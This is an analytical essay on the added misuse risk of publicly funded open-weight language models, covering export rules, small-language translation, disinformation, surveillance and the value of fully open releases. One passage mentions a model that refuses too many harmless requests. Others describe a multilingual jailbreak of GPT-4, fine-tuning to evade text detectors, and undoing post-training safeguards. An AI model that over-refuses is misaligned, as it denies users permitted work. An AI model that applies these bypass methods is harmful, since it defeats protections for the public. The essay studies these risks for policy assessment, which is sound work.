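ChatBIT is much weaker evidence that Llama made China's army more capable. It was a research project with a small set of training examples, and Reuters found no sign of its use in operations. China also had alternatives of its own, such as Qwen-14B, a model of about the same size that Alibaba had published in September 2023, nine months before the ChatBIT paper. If the researchers could have done the same work with Qwen, Llama added little to what they could do, even though they did use it.

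The case also counts against a simple reading of premise 3. Meta released the much stronger Llama 3 in April 2024, yet the researchers' paper that June described work on an old, small model. They may have started before better models appeared, or lacked the hardware for them. Either way, skilled people working for a powerful state used a model well behind the best available. An old public model might also attract military users, but they would be less dangerous than if they had chosen a stronger model available to them.

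### States with weak AI programmes

Countries such as Iran and North Korea have more to gain because they have fewer AI specialists and less computing power. Zhang gives no example of a state, but the six attributes fit such a country well enough. It has plenty of money and time and large organisations, but less skill with AI than a leading company. Its government can buy or smuggle 18 processors far more easily than it can train a competitive model, so it can run the best Chinese open-weight models, and a weaker public model adds little.

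Strong models may be useful to such governments. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. But Opus 4.6 was one of the best closed models of its time, far ahead of Apertus. A public model would add a similar risk only if it were as capable as Opus 4.6 and better than any model the country could download from China.

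Weights give a country a finished model, and the training recipe might also help it make the next one. A country that fears losing access to foreign models could value being able to make its own, as many of the governments behind public models do.

### What published recipes could teach

The formula for added uplift also applies to the data, code, logs and checkpoints in a fully open release. Here the task is training a good model, and the baseline is everything companies and non-state projects have already disclosed.

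Much of the information needed to build a model is already public. Ai2 has published the data, code, logs and hundreds of checkpoints for its OLMo models since 2024. Hugging Face has released FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of English web text. Companies withhold their training data but describe much of their engineering. DeepSeek's V3 report explains how the company trained a 671-billion-parameter model on 2,048 processors, and Meta's Llama 3 report lists the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training.

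| Material | What it saves a new team | What others already offer |
|---|---|---|
| Data and cleaning software | Months of collecting and filtering text | Ample in English, much less in small languages |
| Training code | Writing software that runs across many processors | Several free versions, including from companies |
| Logs | Failed runs and wrong settings | OLMo's logs and accounts in company papers |
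| Checkpoints | Repeating a run to study how skills develop | OLMo's, for models of up to 32 billion parameters |

Public releases are most likely to add something through text in neglected languages, such as Apertus's multilingual data, and through documentation of larger training runs. K2-Horizon's largest model has more than ten times as many parameters as OLMo 3.1 32B. Company papers describe even larger models, but come without the data and the full set of checkpoints. So even if Kimi K3 is the stronger model, K2-Horizon could teach a foreign team something about large training runs that OLMo and the company papers don't. Comparing the strength of the models is not enough to judge what public documentation adds.

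A recipe is of little use without processors, however. Apertus 70B took about 7.1 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The time needed with 1,000 of them is:

7.1 × 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ ÷ 1,000 seconds ≈ 205 days

At $40,000 each, the processors would cost $40 million before electricity, networking and staff. Good logs could save the country up to seven months by helping it avoid a failed run, but they would not reduce the cost of the successful run.

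The countries with the most to learn are therefore those with a thousand or more advanced processors but no team that has trained a large model. A country with far fewer processors couldn't follow the recipe, and China doesn't need it. Even those countries would end up with something like Apertus, which is weaker than the models they can download for free, so the lasting benefit would be a trained staff.

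Documents alone may not teach a team to train large models. If that work depends on unwritten skill, as weapons work does, hiring experienced engineers or joining a foreign research project would help more than reading logs. Checkpoints and code probably make up for some of the missing experience, because a team can repeat each step and compare its results. No study cited here has measured how much they help, so the added risk from published recipes is more uncertain than the added risk from weights.

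### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States once wrote a comparison with open models into its export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule restricted exports of AI processors, but part of it controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about 14 times the number used to train Apertus 70B.

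WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists three exemptions:

- Published weights needed no licence, however powerful the model.
- A closed model built from published weights was exempt if the further training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
- A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations than the most powerful published model required.

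A closed model trained from scratch therefore came under control only if:

operations ≥ max(10²⁶, operations used for the most powerful published model)

If a company had published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed one trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would not have needed a licence. The threshold could "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it.

Both exemptions are based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already available. The last one is based on the assumption that restricting a closed model achieves little when hostile users can download a more powerful one, and the exemption for further training covers only what a developer has added to weights that are already public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes BIS's judgement that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks",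 and the word "currently" left room to change the rule later.

BIS measured a model's power by the number of operations used to train it, which it called a "reasonable proxy" for performance, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). The proxy is easy to apply but can mislead, as the small difference in scores between Apertus 70B and EuroLLM 22B shows. Under the rule, an inefficient public model could have raised the threshold and exempted closed models much more capable than itself. A model with 400 billion parameters, like the one the European Commission wants, would pass 10²⁶ operations after training on about 42 trillion tokens if it used all its parameters on every token.

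The rule also implicitly assumed that anyone could run the most powerful open model (premise 3). That is reasonable for a state but not for a person with $1,000. The simplification suited export controls, which mainly concern states, better than it would suit a decision about ordinary crime.

For public teams, the rule would have favoured publication. BIS claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere on processors under its export controls. Its list of 18 favoured allies, which Gibson Dunn reproduces, left out Switzerland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A Swiss team with a closed model above the threshold would have needed an American licence to send the weights to most countries, but could have published them without one. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the conditions for approved data centres also exempted "intentional publication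 of model weights, data, or code", which covers recipes as well as finished models.

According to the LessWrong essay, every open-weight model automatically counted as published, but the law firm WilmerHale thought it depended on the licence, which might have mattered for models with restrictions on use.

The control on model weights was never really tested in practice. When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no model met the control's conditions. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the control on 19 November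 2026.

The replacement focuses on computing power. Until November, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), American export controls did not stop foreign data centres from renting processors to customers in countries that could not buy them. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced processors to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals roughly 760 H100s, enough to repeat Apertus 70B's training in about nine months.

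## Small languages as an advantage and as a risk

Publicly funded models are most likely to outperform corporate open models in small languages. Companies concentrate on languages with many customers, and governments often fund a model because companies neglect their country's language. If the project succeeds, the public model may handle that language better than any other model people can download. Teachers could use it to prepare lessons, but it could also help scammers impersonate a local bank.

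Propaganda and fraud depend on how well a model writes a language, while surveillance depends on how well it understands one. If one model writes a language better than another, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would also be more useful for surveillance.

### Where public models lead

Xu and colleagues had several models translate news texts and scored the results with a measure called ChrF. It compares short strings of characters in the machine's translation with those in a human one. If P is the share of the machine's strings that also occur in the human translation, and R is the share of the human's strings that the machine reproduced, the usual version of the score is:

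ChrF = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

A perfect match scores 100. The next table shows scores for the smaller Apertus, which has about a quarter as many parameters as Gemma 4. The Romansh translations start from German and the others from English.

| Translation into | Apertus 1.5 8B | EuroLLM 22B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh (Rumantsch Grischun) | 65.7 | 34.4 | 43.9 | 49.3 |
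| Romansh (Vallader) | 60.1 | 35.6 | 41.3 | 39.5 |
| Estonian | 55.8 | 60.9 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Latvian | 54.8 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 54.5 |
| Lithuanian | 52.0 | 56.1 | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 44.2 | 11.3 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| Punjabi | 41.6 | 28.1 | 46.2 | 51.3 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 8.2 | 32.5 | 55.9 | 59.3 |

In Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, Apertus leads Gemma 4 by 16 points in the standard written form, Rumantsch Grischun, and by about 21 in Vallader, a regional variety. EuroLLM leads both Gemma models in Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian. These results show that corporate open models are not better at everything.

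On the Estonian test, EuroLLM leads Gemma 4 by 11.6 points but the older Gemma 3 by only 5.7. The smaller lead is the relevant one, because a propagandist choosing between the two Gemma models would pick the one that scored higher. On a second Estonian test, EuroLLM led the best alternative by about 5 points. The comparison left out Qwen and Kimi, either of which might score higher than Gemma 3.

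Including a language in the training data does not guarantee a lead. Apertus was trained on more than 1,000 languages, yet it is far behind Gemma 4 in Swahili and Punjabi. It also got worse at some languages between versions 1.0 and 1.5. Its ChrF score, which rates translations by comparing characters, fell from 50.7 to 44.2 in Kenyan Swahili and from 60.2 to 47.5 in Filipino. In Cyrillic Serbian it fell from 54.9 to 8.2, possibly because the new version answers in Latin letters, which Serbian speakers also use. Even a perfect translation would score close to zero if it were in the wrong alphabet.

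For most of Apertus's languages, nobody knows whether it outperforms other models. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate quality in the rarest ones, and their data for training the model to follow instructions and reason covers mainly a few dozen languages.

ChrF can also give a clear translation a low score, so the team asked bilingual people to rate some translations without telling them which model had produced each one. For German into Sursilvan, another variety of Romansh, Apertus 1.5 scored 77.1 out of 100, up from 51.8 for version 1.0. EuroLLM scored 3.5 and Mistral's small Ministral 3 scored zero. Apertus scored much lower in Swiss German, at 34.2 for the Bernese dialect and 28.3 for the St. Gallen dialect. The raters did not assess Gemma, so the comparison with Gemma, which is the most important one, rests on ChrF alone.

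### Why the Romansh lead may not last

Apertus 1.0 often mixed up the six varieties of Romansh. To fix this, the Swiss team took existing Romansh texts, identified the variety of each, and machine-translated them into German. The team then trained Apertus to translate the German back into the original Romansh. With this method, called back-translation, the model learns from genuine Romansh even if the German is clumsy. The team used only 5,000 examples per variety, or 30,000 in total.

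Apertus's average ChrF score across the six varieties rose from about 48 to 60 between the two versions, while Gemma 4 averaged 43. That gain accounts for roughly two-thirds of Apertus's current lead over Gemma 4, and Xu and colleagues attribute it to the new examples.

The Romansh examples used to train Apertus are also public. Someone with a suitable server could train Gemma 4 on them and might close much of its gap with Apertus in Romansh, though no published test shows how much. Google could do the same for its next release. Keeping the Apertus weights private while publishing the data would give Romansh speakers only limited protection, because a capable attacker could rebuild much of Apertus's Romansh ability in a stronger model.

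*Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) describes another tool, a translation model for the six varieties built on Meta's NLLB. Its developers released it for non-commercial use, but that condition wouldn't stop a criminal. If this model translates as well as Apertus, comparing Apertus with Gemma alone overstates what Apertus adds.

### Knowledge of the country

Writing a language well is different from knowing about the people who speak it. On SwitzerlandQA, the Swiss team's multiple-choice test of knowledge about Switzerland, the larger Apertus model scored 69.8%. Gemma 4 scored 77.8%, Qwen3.5 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each scored about 74%, and even K2-V2, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 71.2%.

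A propagandist who needs plausible local details might write an article in German with Gemma and use Apertus only to translate it. Evaluators should therefore test the two models together.

### Results from other national models

TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built with European Commission funding, is similarly strong in reading. According to *TildeOpen-30b*, the developer's description of the model, it answered 85.7% of questions about short Icelandic passages correctly, against 70.8% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. The scores were 82.6% and 72.1% in Estonian, and almost equal in English.

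Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and is two generations behind Gemma 4, so these results don't show a lead over today's corporate models. Like Prelude, TildeOpen is a base model with no safety training.

Portugal launched Amália, its model for European Portuguese, in July 2026 (Jungco, 2026, *Portugal Launches ‘Amália,’ an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese*). Amália has less room to add anything because corporate models already write the language well. In the Swiss translation tests, Gemma 4 scored 66.3 into European Portuguese and EuroLLM scored 65.8. A national model can be valuable for other reasons, but the fact that it was built for a language is not evidence that it gives a propagandist a new advantage.

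### How the Swiss team tested disinformation

In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, the report on Apertus 1.0, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) considered a moderately skilled user who produces disinformation in a small language in which Apertus "unlocks a higher quality". They wanted to limit this risk while letting native speakers use the model in their own language. No filter on language ability can do both, because an honest news article and a false one require the same grammar.

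The team used elaborate prompts to generate texts with Apertus and ran them through common detectors of machine-written text. The detectors consistently flagged these texts but not ones written by people. In the smallest languages and dialects, the output was also odd enough for human readers to recognise it without detectors. The team judged the risk "sufficiently mitigated".

For version 1.5, testers also gave the model real texts to imitate and asked for social media posts, short articles and fake profiles of journalists and technology workers. Xu and colleagues report that, in several small and medium-sized languages, they could not produce texts that escaped free online detectors.

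These are useful tests, and few developers publish anything comparable. But detectability is a poor measure of the added risk, because detectors might catch two models' texts equally often while readers find one model's far more convincing. Neither test includes a corporate model, so the results also don't show whether Apertus gives a propagandist anything that Gemma does not.

Detection also helps only if somebody checks the text and acts on the result. Readers rarely paste a message from a neighbour into a detector, and a social media company may not run one for a language with 40,000 speakers. Even a good detector produces many false alarms when propaganda is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of posts are machine-written propaganda, and that a detector flags 95% of these and 2% of all other posts. The share of flagged posts that are propaganda is:

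(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.32

About two-thirds of the flagged posts would be innocent. The problem gets worse if the model succeeds, because ordinary speakers will use it for invitations, homework and business letters. A detector might correctly identify all of these as machine-written without helping anyone find the propaganda.

Attackers can also adapt by having a fluent speaker correct the text before posting it or, if they have the weights, by fine-tuning the model until its output passes the free detectors. The published tests use prompting, which is the easiest method but not the strongest.

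The oddities in version 1.0 were better protection, since readers could notice them without special software. But the Swiss team has since improved the model's Romansh, as the jump in the Sursilvan ratings shows. The reassurance from 2025 is therefore out of date for Romansh, the language in which Apertus has its clearest lead.

### Measuring persuasion instead

In a 2024 experiment with about 8,200 Americans, Josh Goldstein and colleagues compared real foreign propaganda with articles that OpenAI's GPT-3 had written on the same themes. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original articles and 44% of those who read GPT-3's. GPT-3, now an old model, was thus nearly as persuasive as the original propaganda, at least in English and immediately after reading.

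A Romansh version of the study could compare texts by Apertus, by Gemma 4 trained on the published Romansh examples, and by a person. Native speakers would rate the texts without knowing their source, and the researchers would tell them afterwards which claims were false. If the trained Gemma persuaded as many readers as Apertus, publishing the Apertus weights would give little extra help to a propagandist able to train Gemma. To measure how much the weights would help a less skilled propagandist, the researchers would also need to compare Apertus with Gemma as released.

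Persuasive text is only part of an influence operation. Maintaining fake accounts may be harder in a small language community, where people often know one another and a stranger with no local connections attracts attention. But fluent writing in a small language may seem like proof that the writer is local, since outsiders rarely learn the language.

### Weaker safeguards in smaller languages

Safety training often works less well outside English. In 2023, researchers at Brown University showed that translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic got around GPT-4's refusals. Trying several small languages succeeded for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. The attackers didn't need to speak the languages, because they used a translation program for both the requests and the answers.

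This is a serious weakness in a closed model. With an open-weight model, the main concern is that ordinary speakers of small languages may get worse advice than English speakers do.

The manual tests of Apertus 1.5 found this pattern in Cyrillic Serbian. The model refused less often, failed to warn about harmful health claims, and more often accepted a false premise about a real person. When testers asked about a lawsuit that didn't exist, it nearly always rejected the premise in the other languages but not in Serbian. A Serbian speaker who used Apertus to check a false rumour about a neighbour could end up believing it.

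Xu and colleagues still considered Apertus better than other commonly used open-weight models at handling health claims and questions about private people. If that is also true in Serbian, a speaker who switches from one of those models to Apertus could be safer, even though Apertus works less well in Serbian than in German. The team doesn't report the comparison separately for Serbian.

An automated test of version 1.0, using the LinguaSafe benchmark, showed a smaller gap. LinguaSafe scores models on harmful content in 12 languages, and lower scores are better. For crime and illegal activity, the larger Apertus model scored 39.2 in Serbian and 39.1 in English, while the smaller one scored 46.1 in Serbian and 42.5 in English. These low scores are not a good reason to dismiss what the later testers saw, because the two methods test different behaviour in different versions, and Hernández-Cano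 and colleagues also list problems with LinguaSafe.

Serbian is also a poor stand-in for the languages that matter most here. Gemma 4 translates into Cyrillic Serbian far better than Apertus does, at least by ChrF, so an attacker would have little reason to use Apertus for it. Apertus has a clear lead in writing Romansh, but neither the manual safety tests nor LinguaSafe covers that language. The next evaluation should include at least one small language in which Apertus is unusually good.

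### Romani and the fear of surveillance

Some speakers worry more about who might use a model to understand them than about what it might write. *Large language models as attributes of statehood* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) reports fears that a model fluent in Romani could help the authorities eavesdrop on Roma people and police them more heavily. No government funded that model, but a publicly funded one with the same skill would raise the same concern.

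*Comprehensive Conference Summary* (2025), a blog's account of a conference on the Romani language, describes Romani as a protective boundary against police, immigration authorities and fascist groups. Documenting the language helps preserve it but also makes it easier for outsiders to understand. The account points out that Google Translate already offers Romani.

Google's service lowers the added risk of a Romani model but does not remove it. A police force may be unable to send intercepted messages to Google for legal or security reasons. With an open-weight model, it could translate and search thousands of messages on its own computers. The added risk depends on how much better the model is than the best Romani system the police could otherwise run privately, including corporate open models, but no published test compares them.

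Discriminatory surveillance also happens without language models. The American digital-rights group EFF found that police had used "Roma" and an ethnic slur as reasons for searching a database of licence plates. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, entered the slur six times while using a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. Withholding a Romani model would not reduce such searches, but legal limits could. ERGO Network's *Algorithmic bias and its impact on Roma communities* (2026) calls for bans on predictive policing that profiles people or neighbourhoods.

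ERGO Network, a European alliance of Roma organisations, also complains that automated moderation often misses hatred of Roma when people express it through irony, images or coded language. Better language technology might help, but much of the abuse is presumably in majority languages such as Romanian or Hungarian. A model fluent in Romani could therefore expose Roma people's own conversations without doing much to protect them from abuse.

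Apertus's advantage in writing Romansh probably matters less for surveillance, because models tend to understand small languages better than they write them. In tests of version 1.0, both Apertus models scored at least 31 BLEU when translating Vallader into German but no more than 12.2 in the other direction. BLEU is based on matching words, and its scores are only roughly comparable between target languages. Still, corporate models that write poor Romansh may understand it well enough to be used for surveillance.

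Apertus 1.5 can also transcribe speech, so it could be used on telephone calls. In Ukrainian, the larger model got about 31 of every 100 words wrong, while the best of the three corporate audio models in the comparison got about 58 wrong. But the comparison omitted Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released with open weights in 2022, which makes far fewer errors in Ukrainian, so an intelligence service would gain nothing by choosing Apertus to transcribe Ukrainian.

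Many communities want these tools despite the risks. *SMOL* (2025), a collection of professional translations for 115 under-represented languages, reports that speakers consulted for every language expressed only enthusiasm for technology that supports it, but notes that some community members may still prefer to go without. A government that funds a model for a persecuted minority should ask that minority first, because publication may expose people to the police without benefiting them.

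### Weighing the two sides for Romansh

Romansh is a good case for a calculation because Apertus's lead is large and the community is small. About 40,000 people in Switzerland call it their main language. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 of them each save ten minutes a week with Apertus. That comes to about 17,300 hours a year, worth €520,000 at €30 an hour. Suppose also that criminals attempt 1,000 scams a year against Romansh speakers and that each success costs the victim €4,000. Publication does more good than harm as long as the added uplift is below:

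520,000 ÷ (1,000 × 4,000) = 0.13

The model would have to raise the scammers' success rate by 13 percentage points to cancel the speakers' gain, which seems unlikely. Nearly all Romansh speakers also read German, so a scammer can already write to them in German with Gemma. The model adds only the extra trust that a message in Romansh inspires, and a scammer could gain some of that trust by using the separate translation model or a bilingual accomplice.

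If existing tools are subtracted from the criminals' gain, they should be subtracted from the speakers' gain too. If half of the speakers would do just as well with the other translation model, or with Apertus on a website that the Swiss team controls, publishing the weights is worth only €260,000 to the speakers and the limit falls to 6.5 points.

The experiment with native speakers could test whether the uplift stays below the limit. If Apertus and the best alternative each fooled half of their readers, about 80 readers per group would put the upper 95% confidence bound on the difference at 13 points. Lowering that bound to 6.5 points would take about 320 readers per group, which is feasible but a noticeable share of such a small community.

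The balance of benefit and risk could be different for Estonian. It has about 1.1 million speakers, so the same habits would save them time worth roughly €14 million a year. But Estonia borders Russia, and a successful influence campaign during a security crisis could do far more damage than a scam. If one campaign a year threatened €1 billion of harm, raising its chance of success by just 1.4 percentage points would cancel the speakers' gain. Russia's government can already hire fluent Estonian speakers and use other models, so EuroLLM may raise that chance by less. Its translation scores are not enough to tell, and an experiment with readers would need about 7,000 people per group to rule out an increase that small.

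## The benefits of a model that is not the best available

The case for publishing public models depends on criminals already having better tools, but everyone else has those tools too. If a scammer has no use for Apertus because Gemma 4 is stronger and free, a teacher, a hospital or a town council may have no use for it either. In that case, publishing it would not be worth even a small risk.

Lu and colleagues also worry that few people will use a government's model, since it has to compete with many commercial and open ones, and that the investment would then have little value. They cite a 2025 report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together held 88% of the business market for models accessed through a programming interface.

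The objection works for anyone who cares only about the quality of the output, apart from speakers of the few languages that a public model writes best. But lawful users may also care where the training data came from, whether the model complies with the law, whether outsiders can inspect it, and whether they can count on keeping it. Let Q be what a model's output is worth to a user and A what these other properties are worth. With asterisks for the best alternative, the added benefit is:

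max(0, (Q + A) − (Q* + A*))

Scammers get almost no value from any model's properties other than the quality of its output. As a made-up example, suppose a canton would get output worth €100,000 a year from a corporate model and €92,000 from a public one. It would gain from choosing the public model only if that model's other properties were worth over €8,000 a year more to it than the corporate model's.

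### What lawful users might value

Any open-weight model provides assured supply. A canton that has downloaded Gemma can keep using it whatever Google does, and can process confidential documents on its own servers. A public model only makes the supply of future versions more secure. The Swiss team plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027, for example, whereas a company can stop publishing its models at any time.

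Public models have a clearer advantage in documented training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades these summaries from A+ to F on their openness and their usefulness to people such as copyright holders.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
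| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias, a French company | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus 1.0 | Swiss public institutions | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Apertus is far better documented than the corporate models that outperform it on general tests. But Pleias is better documented still, so a model doesn't need government backing to be documented well. Companies have also started to publish the required summaries. Only four developers had published one in March 2026, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). The Lab has since found 80 summaries, though it could not find one for 46 other models that it thinks need one.

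A summary reveals much less than the data itself. The EU's template for training data summaries lets developers state the amount of text by ticking a box, and the largest category covers anything above 10 trillion tokens. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) ticked that box for Apertus 1.5 and added the actual figure, 17 trillion. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the required summaries also leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. Anyone can download the Apertus datasets and inspect them.

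Legal compliance became more valuable in August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fines apply to developers, but a public office, unlike a swindler, may still prefer not to build a service on a model that regulators could bar.

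A model that is open to inspection can still have flaws. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Open data makes it easier to look for the source of a bias, but somebody still has to find it and retrain the model.

### Who uses Apertus

People had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo. Its community lead knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 derived models. That is about 57,000 downloads for each known deployment. Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system can fetch the same files repeatedly. The number of known deployments may also be too low, since an office that runs Apertus privately doesn't have to tell anyone.

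The canton of Ticino is the best-documented user of Apertus. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* explains that cantonal employees may use online translators such as DeepL, but must remove personal details by hand when necessary. A translation tool in the canton's own data centre avoids this step. The company Artificialy built one by fine-tuning the smaller Apertus model, and the canton planned to test it with about 100 employees.

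In Artificialy's own tests, the smaller Apertus scored 90% before fine-tuning and 94% afterwards. Meta's much larger Llama Scout scored 91.4%. Llama might have improved just as much with the same training, so these results don't show that Apertus was the better starting point.

The canton could have kept its documents private without Apertus, because Artificialy's product had previously used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral that also runs on a customer's own machines. Unlike Mixtral, Apertus came with documented training data, which the canton's head of systems called an important reason for switching. Artificialy's chief executive said good test results were a prerequisite. Ticino's experience therefore supports the reply to the symmetry objection, but only for a model that already does the job well.

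AI Singapore told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus for one version of SEA-LION because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. It then released its own post-training data for that version, so outsiders can trace the model's training from beginning to end. They couldn't do this with a version built on Gemma, because Google has not published Gemma's training data.

AI Singapore chose Apertus for its documented data, but it still builds on corporate models too. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists Apertus and three corporate models as foundations for SEA-LION. One of the three is Gemma, and Google DeepMind says the version AI Singapore chose has a long context window, processes images and covers many languages.

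Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs Apertus on local machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to Anchisi and Rietz-Pankoke's *Apertus 1.5: Building the next generation of open AI infrastructure* (2026). A Bajour editor values the model's transparency, although Gemma could presumably search the same transcripts.

The main counterexample comes from the Zurich agency Liip, which tried Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 followed instructions better than its predecessor and more readily indicated when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models in faithfulness, Liip's highest priority, which means that the sources support every part of an answer. Documented training data can't make up for unsupported answers about rubbish collection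 or residence permits.

The Swiss team is trying to learn more about such failures. It will receive feedback that users of Lumo, an AI assistant from the Swiss company Proton, choose to share, under an agreement described in Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). But if Apertus improves enough to satisfy Liip, it will also lose some of the weakness that makes it unattractive to criminals.

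None of these cases measures how much Apertus adds. Ticino could measure it by giving its translators Apertus and a Gemma model, both fine-tuned the same way, without revealing which is which. If the translators preferred Gemma, the canton would have to decide how much quality to give up for documented data.

### What a fully open release contains

Prelude 9B, the OpenEuroLLM consortium's base model, is an example of a fully open release, which includes more than the weights. OpenEuroLLM published everything under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

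| Part | Status in December 2026 | What it allows that final weights alone do not |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Available, including those from before and after the final phase | Finding out when a skill or a fault appeared |
| Training data | Available except for the final phase | Searching for private, copyrighted or dangerous text |
| Code and settings | Available | Repeating the training, or changing one thing and repeating it |
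| Logs | Available | Spotting unstable periods and comparing a new run with the original |
| Test scores and software | Available | Checking the developers' results |

In the short final phase, called annealing, developers usually train on selected high-quality text while making smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. They choose this text to improve the finished model, so it can have a large effect for its size. Until OpenEuroLLM releases its annealing text, nobody outside the consortium can repeat the whole run or check whether the text included questions from the tests on which Prelude did well. Researchers can still study everything up to the checkpoint just before annealing.

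Few researchers could afford to repeat the training run. It took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 375,000 hours on one H100 processor at 40% efficiency. Most will use the checkpoints or train much smaller models on parts of the data.

Apertus 1.5 also comes with a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. A company that finds that the finished model refuses too many harmless requests could start from the first checkpoint, which rarely refuses them, and do the later training differently.

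### Studying how models learn and what they memorise

Researchers can learn more by combining checkpoints with the training data. In 2023, EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 checkpoints each. Its developers counted how often particular numbers and names appeared in the training text, then tested the checkpoints on questions about them. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to depend on those counts only about 45% of the way through training. Someone with only the final weights could not have found the counts or when accuracy began to depend on them.

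Open data also makes it much easier to detect memorised text. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave EleutherAI's GPT-J the openings of passages from its training data and checked whether it continued them word for word. They concluded that GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of the data. When a company keeps its data secret, researchers have to guess which texts the model might have seen.

The Swiss team tried to prevent memorisation in version 1.0 with the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens when calculating what the model should learn, so the model never practises a whole passage. *Apertus*, the published version of Hernández-Cano and colleagues' report, describes a strong reduction in word-for-word recall without a loss of performance on other tasks. Outsiders can test this because they have the passages, which is more useful to an office worried about copyright or personal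 data than a developer's assurance.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data

The research most relevant to misuse is about whether developers can keep a model from learning dangerous facts. If they can, criminals who strip the safeguards have much less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

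The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed only in their data, so any difference in knowledge came from the filtering or from chance. One crude filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, which was about one document in twelve. A more selective version passed the flagged documents to a small language model, which put the harmless ones back.

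The team measured dangerous knowledge with two versions of the biology questions in WMDP. In the multiple-choice version, the model sees four answers together. In the cloze version, it rates each answer separately, so it has fewer clues. Guessing scores about 25% on both. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Filtering | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
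|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, with the gentler filter in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

Both filters lowered the cloze score to about the level of guessing. They were less effective on the multiple-choice test, where, after correcting for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 24% and the filtered models 12% to 14%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which could explain some of the remaining score. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

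The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subjects. The filtering held up far longer than safeguards added after training, which people can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unintentionally weakened those added safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

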